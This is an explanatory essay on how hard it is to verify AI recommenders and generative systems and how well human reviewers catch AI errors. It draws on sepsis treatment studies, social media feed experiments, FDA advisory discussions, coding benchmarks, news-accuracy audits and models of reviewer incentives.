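Gottesman and colleagues found some faults without knowing any counterfactual outcomes. The policies they trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Almost all such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the policies were recommending an option that doctors had rarely tried. The recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers changed only the random starting point of the step that grouped similar patients, the new policies matched the original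 on 26% of treatment choices.

Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre involved in the project, announced in October 2018 that the next step was to trial the AI Clinician in UK hospitals. The developers have since shown its recommendations to off-duty doctors, without affecting anyone's care. The registry entry for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a bedside study with 64 patients, which had not started enrolling as of February 2026. The study will test only whether the system can run in a working ward. A large randomised trial is planned for later to test whether it helps patients.

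On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The ARISE FLUIDS trial tested a related strategy. It randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients at 51 sites to less fluid with earlier vasopressors, or to more fluid with later vasopressors, according to RPH Research Foundation's *Major sepsis study published in leading medical journal*. *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, from St Emlyn's, reports that patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. This counts against the idea that most patients would benefit from a shift toward less fluid and more vasopressor. The AI Clinician could still be right about which patients need that shift, because the trial didn't test individual advice.

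Newer systems are still tested mostly on old records. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a system to decide when to add vasopressin as a second drug to raise blood pressure. They tested it on records of 10,217 patients from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. The system would have given vasopressin to 87% of them, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the system's advice. The researchers adjusted for the patients' recorded condition and tested for false associations, such as a link between the advice and dying in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered time blocks. They acknowledge that something missing from the records could still have influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A trial at the Cleveland Clinic is now comparing early with standard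 use of vasopressin in 300 patients, but it does not test the system's advice.

Good average results can also hide failures in harder cases. In Sivaraman and colleagues' off-policy evaluation of 6,928 patients, their system did better than doctors overall, but its advantage disappeared when patients had abnormal readings in several organ systems or when the plausible treatments varied widely. Doctors need the most help in such cases, since guidelines already cover the straightforward ones.

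### What a randomised test settles

A randomised test uses chance to decide which patients or users get the new system's recommendations. Unrecorded frailty will then be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from the recommendations. The test evaluates the system as a whole and doesn't show which individual recommendations were right. If 60% of patients recover with the new system and 55% with the old one, the new system may still have harmed some patients.

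The test measures what happens when people use the recommendations, which may not reflect how good the recommendations are. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that randomly gave some caseworkers software recommending employment programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored the software, so the pilot could provide little evidence about whether its advice was good.

People can also do better than the advice they receive. Sivaraman and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 228 physicians chose treatments for complex sepsis cases, and a panel of five experts had rated every option in advance. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendation. Without AI advice, the figure was 47.1%, and the difference from 56.3% could be due to chance.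 Many physicians improved on poor recommendations by choosing a similar but better treatment. The cases were written descriptions with no patient outcomes, so which treatments counted as optimal depended on the experts' opinions.

Randomised tests vary widely in how much work they take. A hospital trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18%. A website with a million users in each group can measure the difference between two click rates of around 5% to within 0.06 percentage points, often in a matter of days.

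Randomisation is less reliable when users affect each other. Suppose a navigation app finds a back street that saves ten minutes and recommends it to a random 1% of drivers. They arrive early, so the test looks like a success. But if the company recommends the street to everyone, it fills with cars and the saving disappears. The company could randomise whole cities instead, though twenty cities make a much smaller sample than millions of drivers. Harm that develops slowly is also hard to detect, because few companies will keep a large group of users on an old system for years.

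### Testing a social media feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised test on the social network X that did not need the company's cooperation. The 1,256 US participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they browsed. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds were left unchanged.

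Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term trend in US partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling.

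They found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on X, although a larger study might have found a small one. A company that looked only at these figures would have had little reason to prefer one feed over another.

The experiment has both weaknesses of randomised tests. It changed what participants saw but not what other people wrote, and if X demoted hostile posts for everyone, users might write fewer of them. It also lasted only ten days, so the effect may fade or grow over a longer period. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on polarization over up to three months, but they changed the feeds in other ways, such as showing posts in chronological order.

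### Choosing the goal

Even a perfect randomised test can't determine which outcome a recommender should improve. Social media companies often rank posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will reply to a post or linger on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined how well this ranking serves users on Twitter (now X).

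For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown first and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They did not randomise anyone's feed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers typically varied.

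| What users reported | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to a political out-group in the tweets | +0.24 |
| Their own feelings about their political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised tests found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. The ranking therefore succeeds if the goal is time spent. If the goal is to show people what they say they want, it is barely better than showing the newest tweets first, and for political tweets it is worse.

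Ranking by what users say they want has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues simulated it, the selected tweets were less angry and less partisan. This was mainly because the ranking removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets per user. A platform could choose from far more, so its results might differ.

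Medical recommenders need a goal too. The vasopressin system's developers had to decide how much weight to give survival, blood pressure and several other measures of health. A system can do well under one set of weights and badly under another, much as a teacher's score can accurately reflect test results but be a poor measure of good teaching.

### When a recommender is easier to check than a predictor

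The common claim that recommendations are hard to check holds for most single recommendations, because we never see what the other options would have led to. It also holds for a system as a whole when nobody can run a randomised test, since old records are a poor substitute, especially for long series of decisions.

A platform that can randomise may learn more about its recommender in a week than a lender learns about its default predictions in three years. The platform can show any user either of two rankings and measure clicks or survey answers from everyone in the test, whereas the lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it approved. This advantage applies only to outcomes that appear quickly, so the platform may know almost nothing about the effects of its feed over a decade.

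The distinction between predictions and recommendations also weakens once people act on a prediction. To find out whether its deterioration program saves lives, a hospital has to know what would have happened to the same patients without the alerts. A treatment recommendation depends on the same kind of counterfactual outcome.

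## How hard is it to check a system that generates?

Checking generated content rarely requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. A doctor can check a discharge summary, for example, by comparing it with the patient's record. But there may be a lot of text to check and no single right answer. A computer can do most of the checking for some generating tasks, while for others even experts disagree about the result.

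### Why generated content looks like the hard case

In November 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked an advisory committee how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI. According to *Generative AI* (Craven, 2024), Aldo Badano, who directs an FDA division for imaging and software, listed the main problems. Inputs and outputs are open-ended, which makes it hard to define what a device is for. The underlying model often comes from another company, and some models keep changing. Models also "hallucinate", or produce false content. Users may not understand how a device works, developers may lack enough varied test data, and a device may perform differently in hospitals than in tests.

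FDA's briefing paper *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains why open-endedness makes testing hard. People can type anything into a chatbot, so no one can reasonably be expected to test every input. Slightly rewording a request can change the answer, and some devices give different answers to the same request by design. False statements can also look authentic. For instance, a program meant to summarise a consultation might add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned.

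Variation between runs makes each test less informative. One test on a scan is enough if a program that measures tumours always gives the same volume for that scan, but one good answer from a chatbot shows little if its answers vary. To be 95% confident that the chatbot goes wrong less than 1% of the time on a particular question, a tester needs about 300 answers in a row without an error. Even then, the result may not hold if a patient words the question differently.

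According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee also worried that human-like text could lead people to rely on a device too much. Members recommended measuring how often a device hallucinates and how repeatable its outputs are.

This is a strong case, but much of it concerns generative technology rather than generated content. Badano said many of the problems might exist in other technologies, although generative AI makes them worse. Face-matching software can also come from another company and do worse in real use than in tests. The FDA paper adds that researchers are trying generative models on older tasks, such as outlining or classifying parts of an image, and that existing test methods may still work for some generative devices. A generative model that only outlines tumours is a measuring system, and a hospital can check it like any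 other measuring system.

### What length does to a check

Suppose a report contains 400 factual claims, and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that the whole report is right is

0.99^400 ≈ 1.8%

On average, the report contains four errors. A reader who spends a minute on each claim needs almost seven hours to check them all. Checking a random tenth of the claims takes 40 minutes, but if there are four errors, the reader will miss all of them about two times in three.

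A minute per claim is optimistic for specialised work. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts compared facts in AI-written medical conclusions with research reviews on the same questions. They needed about six minutes per fact, so 400 facts would take about 40 hours. When two experts judged whether the review supported a generated fact, they agreed only 69% of the time.

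Errors in real reports are rarely independent. If the claims are right or wrong together in groups of ten, because each group relies on one source, the report has only 40 chances to go wrong, and 67% of such reports contain no errors. The average is still four errors per report, so the faulty ones contain about twelve each. A small sample can detect these faulty reports more easily, as long as the sampled claims come from many different sources.

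Length can make other output types hard to check too. If a laboratory program measures 400 blood samples with the same error rate, the chance that every result is correct is also 1.8%. But one wrong result leaves the other 399 usable, whereas an early mistake in a report can undermine every later claim that depends on it.

Nobody can read every output of a widely used system this carefully. Badano described three ways to evaluate generative devices, and FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024) note a weakness of each. Standard test sets allow large comparisons, but a model may overfit to them. Expert review is flexible and clinically relevant, but it is subjective and takes a lot of resources. Automated graders need careful oversight, partly because information can leak between the grader and the model it grades.

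### Running tests on code

Code is one of the easier kinds of generated content to check, because a computer can run it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model generates a code change, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem.

The people who maintain such projects apply a stricter standard than passing the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written changes for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Most of the changes had passed the tests, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed.

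That figure allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores.

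Some of the rejected code worked but was long-winded or ignored the project's standards, and the tests measured neither. Other changes broke something else in the project or failed to fix the original problem. A test tries only particular inputs, so code can pass and still fail on others. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

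Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, which models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. METR found such a fault in only one of the 27 problems it checked for this, but OpenAI had picked problems where faulty tests were more likely.

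Despite these faults, tests have a big practical advantage over maintainer review. Once written, they can score every new model with little work beyond running the code, whereas METR would need the maintainers to review each new model's changes from scratch.

### Checking claims against sources

The usual way to check a news summary is to split it into claims and compare each one with a source, because a summary can't be tested by running it, as code can. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a large test of AI assistants. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They rated each answer as a whole rather than claim by claim, but they still had to consider whether the facts were right and whether the sources supported the claims.

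EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers from AI assistants. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with below 25% for each of the other assistants. The study used free versions from May and June 2025, so these are not error rates for current models.

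Sourcing and accuracy are separate problems, because a true claim can be cited to a source that doesn't support it, and a source can contain a false claim. In an answer about Elon Musk, Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to material from another outlet that contained none of the information. Someone who compared the answer only with the segment might have found the words there and approved them.

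How often answers had problems also depended on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar. These percentages are related to how hard the answers were to check, though they don't measure it directly. The number of host countries is fixed, but a death toll keeps changing, so the journalists had to judge each answer about it by what was known on the day.

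The work took 271 journalists. Project teams then reviewed every significant problem the journalists had reported, a check better suited to removing false alarms than to finding errors the journalists had missed. By the time the EBU published the results in October, ChatGPT's free version was using a newer model.

To check the citations in a research report, a reader has to read the linked pages. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports by 14 models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages often didn't support the claims. When the models searched more, their factual accuracy fell, while the links looked as good as before. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which between 78% and 94% of citations supported their claims, depending on the system. On another,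 which used real user requests, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

A source that supports a claim may still be outdated or disputed, and some claims have no citation because they combine several sources. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) therefore asked specialists to check claims against the wider scientific literature. Each specialist chose research questions on which they had published, and AI systems wrote reports on those questions. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the claims to be checked. They had added an error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification, to four-fifths of these test claims.

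Working from scratch, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Given the mix of claims, they probably missed between a quarter and a half of the errors. Over four further rounds, AI agents challenged the existing verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. The agents also became more capable from round to round, so the change in the specialists' task doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the result fits Christiano's view that people can often confirm an error once another system has pointed it out.

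### Using language models as graders

If expert time is too scarce, a language model can grade the outputs. Developers usually give the model a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and compare its verdicts with the experts'. Model grading works much better for some criteria than for others, even on the same text.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) built rubrics for AI answers about politics with the help of senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals. Other experts then applied the rubrics independently. *NewsBench* reports their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.83 for classifying a source, for example as scholarly or journalistic, but only 0.39 for judging whether the evidence supported a claim.

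The AI graders showed a similar pattern. Wilde and colleagues scored them against the experts' final verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The graders scored 0.95 at identifying state-controlled media, 0.75 at classifying sources and 0.69 at checking claims, where they tended to reject valid ones. Because the experts often disagreed before settling on a verdict, it is unclear how much of the shortfall from a perfect score is due to grader error.

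Even a grader that wrongly rejects a modest share of true claims produces many false alarms, because most claims are true. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a grader catches 70% of them but also rejects 10% of the true ones. It flags 130 claims, of which 35 are false. At six minutes each, an expert can check the flagged claims in 13 hours instead of spending 100 hours on all 1,000, but 15 false claims get through.

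Graders also have biases unrelated to the rubric. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that language models comparing two answers often favoured the one they saw first, and that some preferred longer answers even when the extra text added nothing. A developer can correct for order by running each comparison twice, with the answers swapped, and ignoring verdicts that change. A preference for length is harder to remove because longer answers are sometimes better. Since models tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own, several similar graders may all make the same mistake.

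Simpler automatic scores have problems too. BLEU, one of the best-known reference-based scores, counts the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference answer. It can therefore rate "bleeding" and "no bleeding" as similar, although they mean opposite things. At the FDA meeting, the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar said that such measures fail to capture medical context, and described newer ones that account for negation and anatomy.

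Another option is to learn from corrections that people make anyway. Bernardo Bizzo told the same meeting about early work on tracking the changes that radiologists make to AI-drafted reports before signing them. This takes little extra work and covers real cases, but it can't reveal errors that the radiologists overlooked.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some generated work has a definite final answer, which avoids most of these problems. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The same formula can be written in many ways, and a language model might make mistakes when comparing two versions, so the researchers had the AI systems calculate a number from each formula that they could compare directly with the expert's number.

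OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they learned that the original solutions to those problems contained subtle errors. After the experts corrected the solutions, all of those answers were right.

The answers are numbers that nobody could guess, so if a model and an expert reach the same one, both are very probably right. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and someone has to find out which. The better the model, the more often the expert is the one who is wrong. Suppose 8% of the experts' solutions contain errors. If a model is wrong 30% of the time, and its errors are independent of the experts', the expert alone is wrong in about one in six disagreements. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, that share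 rises to about four in five. An evaluator who treats the experts' answers as correct would then be penalising correct work in most disagreements.

Wrong labels cause the same problem for a tumour program, so it isn't specific to generation.

The check also covers only the final number. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that a matching number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. Two mistakes may cancel out, or a method may work only for the values in the question. A physicist who needs only the number can accept this, but one who wants to apply the derivation to a new case has to read it.

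### From mechanical checks to contested judgment

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, observes that some checks on AI-generated mathematics are "cheap and bounded", while others take nearly as much skill as doing the work. A student can check an integral by differentiating it, but needs to know a lot about both modelling and epidemics to judge whether an equation is a good model of an epidemic. Other generated content varies in the same way. The table is ordered roughly from tasks that a computer can check to those that depend on contested judgment.

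| Generating task | Best available check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer checks every step | A statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
| Calculation with a numerical answer | Comparison with an expert's number | Errors in the key, or a faulty argument |
| Code | Automated tests, then review by a maintainer | Failures on untested inputs |
| Discharge summary | A doctor compares it with the record | Omissions that matter to the next doctor |
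| Research report | Specialists check each claim against the literature | Subtle errors and important work left out |
| Persuasive essay | Readers or experts rate it | Faults that the raters don't notice or don't agree are faults |

The order isn't strict, since a short report on a settled subject can be easier to check than a large program with few tests. A single answer can also contain parts from both ends of the table. One of the EBU's questions was whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator. Journalists can check the election results in an answer, but they may disagree about whether those results justify calling him a dictator.

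Much of the difficulty in the lower rows comes from the questions, not from generation. If specialists can't agree on whether a drug prevents strokes, a program that outputs only "yes" or "no" is as hard to check as an essay that reaches the same conclusion. A system that doesn't generate can also have several acceptable answers, since two treatments can be equally good for a patient. Developers can often reduce variation between runs by changing a setting, and they can restrict what users may enter.

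Generation does add a difficulty, because each output is new and old reference answers may not apply to it. A hospital can reuse radiologists' labels to test one tumour program after another. But if a doctor approves one program's summary of a patient's stay, that approval doesn't carry over to another program's summary, which may leave out an allergy or add a drug the patient never took. The hospital can reuse a list of facts that every summary should contain, but no list can cover every false statement a program might add, so someone has to read new summaries each time the hospital changes its program.

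Checking a system takes more work when it generates content than when it produces measurements with stable reference answers. Most of this extra work disappears when a mechanical check works on new outputs. Lean's kernel does this for proofs, and automated tests do it less completely for code.

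## Do human reviewers catch errors better in some output types?

Many oversight rules depend on a person noticing when an AI system is wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to spot anomalies, override outputs and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A checklist can confirm that they were warned about this bias, but Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that finding out whether they catch errors requires studying how they behave. Existing studies don't show that people are worse at catching errors in generated content than in other outputs. Having something to check the output against seems to matter more.

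### Teams of people and AI

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. They report the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (team's average − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation

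A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Experiments | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from set options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI alone better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People alone better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

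On average, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses came from decision tasks, where the AI typically measures, predicts or recommends something. Teams gained slightly on creation tasks, where you would expect the largest losses if people were especially bad at checking generated content. The gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 effect sizes, and one experiment can supply several. But the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

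This runs against the common claim, but it is only indirect evidence about catching errors, because people doing a creation task may not be checking much. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people supply the ideas while the AI fills in routine parts, which can improve the result without anyone finding a mistake.

Even when the person does act as a checker, the team's accuracy combines two things:

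team accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − as

People reviewing an AI's answers can correct wrong ones but also spoil right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study in which people used the same interface for two tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate at both. In classifying photos of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred answers. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so they spoiled about four more answers per hundred than they corrected. The number they corrected is unknown, because they might have corrected two and spoiled six, or corrected 15 and spoiled 19.

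Both of these are measuring systems, because a bird's species and a review's authenticity are already facts. The two cases differed in how well people did the task on their own. Across all experiments, g differed by 1.00 depending on whether people or the AI did better alone, more than twice the 0.46 difference between creation and decision tasks.

These two factors may also be hard to separate. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative AI. In those experiments, the AI clearly outperformed people on decision tasks and did about as well as people on creation tasks. Comparing the two kinds of task therefore partly means comparing how skilled people are relative to the AI.

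The newer analysis again found that human-AI teams did worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), based on the 54 experiments that had tested the AI alone. Using generative AI evidently isn't enough to produce the gain suggested by the earlier results on creation tasks.

### Explanations that allow a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason why people do well with AI on some tasks and badly on others. It argues that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze, trust the AI or ignore it. If the AI draws the path, they can check whether it crosses a wall. The path is a certificate, like the subset of numbers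 that adds up to 9. It is one-sided in the same way, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way through.

When answers are easy to check, even a poor AI system can help. Suppose someone solves 80% of problems alone and can recognise every right answer from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the two succeed independently, the person will get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right with the AI's help.

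Most explanations in this research instead show which features influenced the AI, such as a defendant's age, but an AI can reach a wrong answer for plausible reasons or a right one for bad reasons. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They also did so in three of the other 24 cases, but in those three the same was true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

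The pattern is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. Experiments that classify the explanations before the results are known would be a fairer test.

Output type explains these results less well. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia settles where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked the film, because the next paragraph may call it terrible. Yet both answers report something already true, and both explanations highlight text. Predictions about people are even harder to verify. No explanation can show that a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on things nobody can know yet.

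### Risk scores in the laboratory and at work

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether people can tell how far to trust a risk score. They recruited 1,156 people online to estimate the chance that criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their trial, and 732 to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real cases. The researchers scored each estimate as

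score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of 50% always scores 0.75.

| Who made the estimate | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the risk score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the risk score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who made their own estimate first, then saw it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
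| People who saw it and learned each outcome afterwards | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The risk score alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Seeing the score made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the score alone, and they judged it poorly. The researchers divided the participants who saw the score into ten groups by task and by how the score was presented. People did not rate the score as more accurate in any group when it had been more accurate on their 40 cases, and in three groups they tended to rate it as less accurate. Only one group relied on it more for the cases where it came closer to the outcome.

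That last test is harsh because a risk score can do badly on a single case without being wrong. The fourth row of the table shows a related problem. People who learned each outcome shifted their estimates towards 0% and 100%, as if every case had a knowable answer, and became less accurate than people who only saw the score.

Reviewers in a real workplace did better at catching errors. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives call workers a score from 1 to 20 for families reported for possible child maltreatment. For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

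When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Their suspicions seem to have been sound, because among the investigated cases, more than half of those the tool had scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were less successful at overriding scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk cases for investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's agreement to drop one. They investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake.

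The output type was the same in both studies, so it can't explain why the call workers did better. One likely reason is that they had other evidence, since they had heard the call and could look up the county's records, which still contained the correct information. Green and Chen's online participants saw only the facts that the model had used, plus the defendant's race and gender in the criminal cases, so they had little to check the score against. The call workers were also trained professionals who had made these decisions before the tool existed, while the online participants were lay people. The studies don't show how much each difference mattered.

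The workers also seem to have corrected individual scores without realising that the software had a fault. Reviewers can catch errors in individual outputs and still miss a fault in the system, especially if nobody compares the corrections.

### Images, facts and generated text

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis and fault detection, where the correct answer already exists. Typically, a pilot overlooks a problem because no warning appeared. Research on the opposite tendency, in which people reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, mostly concerns forecasts. This suggests that people might trust measurements too much and predictions too little.

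Other findings fit this pattern less well. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which high-quality AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' diagnoses because the radiologists weighted them incorrectly. Fact-checking, like diagnosis, concerns a question that already has an answer, and Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people doing it gave confident AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. The best policy was to use the AI's prediction when its confidence was high and leave the other cases to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost no benefit.

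The physicians who improved on poor recommendations in the sepsis experiment, a laboratory task, could draw on their own medical knowledge.

In the clearest test of generated text with planted errors, specialists checked AI-written research reports. They missed many errors when they worked from scratch but did much better when AI agents gave them evidence to weigh, as we would expect from Fok and Weld's argument.

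People who lack such evidence may rely on signs that have little to do with accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as evidence that a chatbot was right. Experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, even though tests can miss faults.

There is also evidence from ordinary peer review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. Checking whether a reference exists isn't hard, since anyone can search for its title, so the reviewers presumably didn't look. We can't tell from this estimate what share of invented references reviewers catch, because it leaves out the papers they rejected or corrected.

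### Why rare errors get through

People check less carefully when a system is nearly always right, and they miss a disproportionate share of its rare errors, as Naito notes from earlier research on automation. This applies equally to tumour measurements and discharge summaries.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a program makes errors in 100 of 1,000 summaries and reviewers catch 80. A better version makes only 10 errors, but the reviewers have become less attentive and catch 5. Missed errors fall from 20 to 5, so patients are safer. But the hospital knows only about the errors that reviewers catch, which fall from 80 to 5, so the program appears 16 times better even though missed errors fell only fourfold. If the hospital then uses it for five times as many summaries, reviewers will miss 25 errors, more than the original 20.

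### What it costs to keep reviewers attentive

Careful checking takes effort, and an employer usually can't see how much a reviewer puts in. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton argue that motivating reviewers therefore costs more as AI improves. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument, and Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

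In a simple case, an employer pays a reviewer an amount R for each output that is correct after review. The AI is wrong with probability p. Careful review catches every error but costs the reviewer effort worth k, while a reviewer who just clicks "approve" catches none. Careful review is worthwhile for the reviewer only if

R × p ≥ k

If k is 50 pence, the employer has to pay £5 per correct output when the AI is wrong one time in ten, £50 when it is wrong one time in a hundred, and £500 for one time in a thousand. Nearly all of that money goes on outputs that were already correct. Yin and colleagues prove that, in their model, no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem, although more complicated rules might make the cost rise more slowly.

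In their model, reviewers weigh only pay against effort. Doctors and child welfare workers also care about the people affected, which may keep them attentive for less money. The Wharton summary expresses doubt that professional norms are enough when an AI rarely fails, but this argument is theoretical, and measuring the effect would require studies of real workplaces.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If an employer puts a known error in 5% of outputs and pays £10 whenever the reviewer corrects one, a careful reviewer earns an average of 50 pence per output, however rarely the AI itself is wrong. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted errors, so the employer might make small changes to the AI's outputs or reuse the AI's past mistakes. The employer would also learn what share of planted errors reviewers catch, which is the kind of evidence that Langer and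 colleagues think a serious test of oversight needs.

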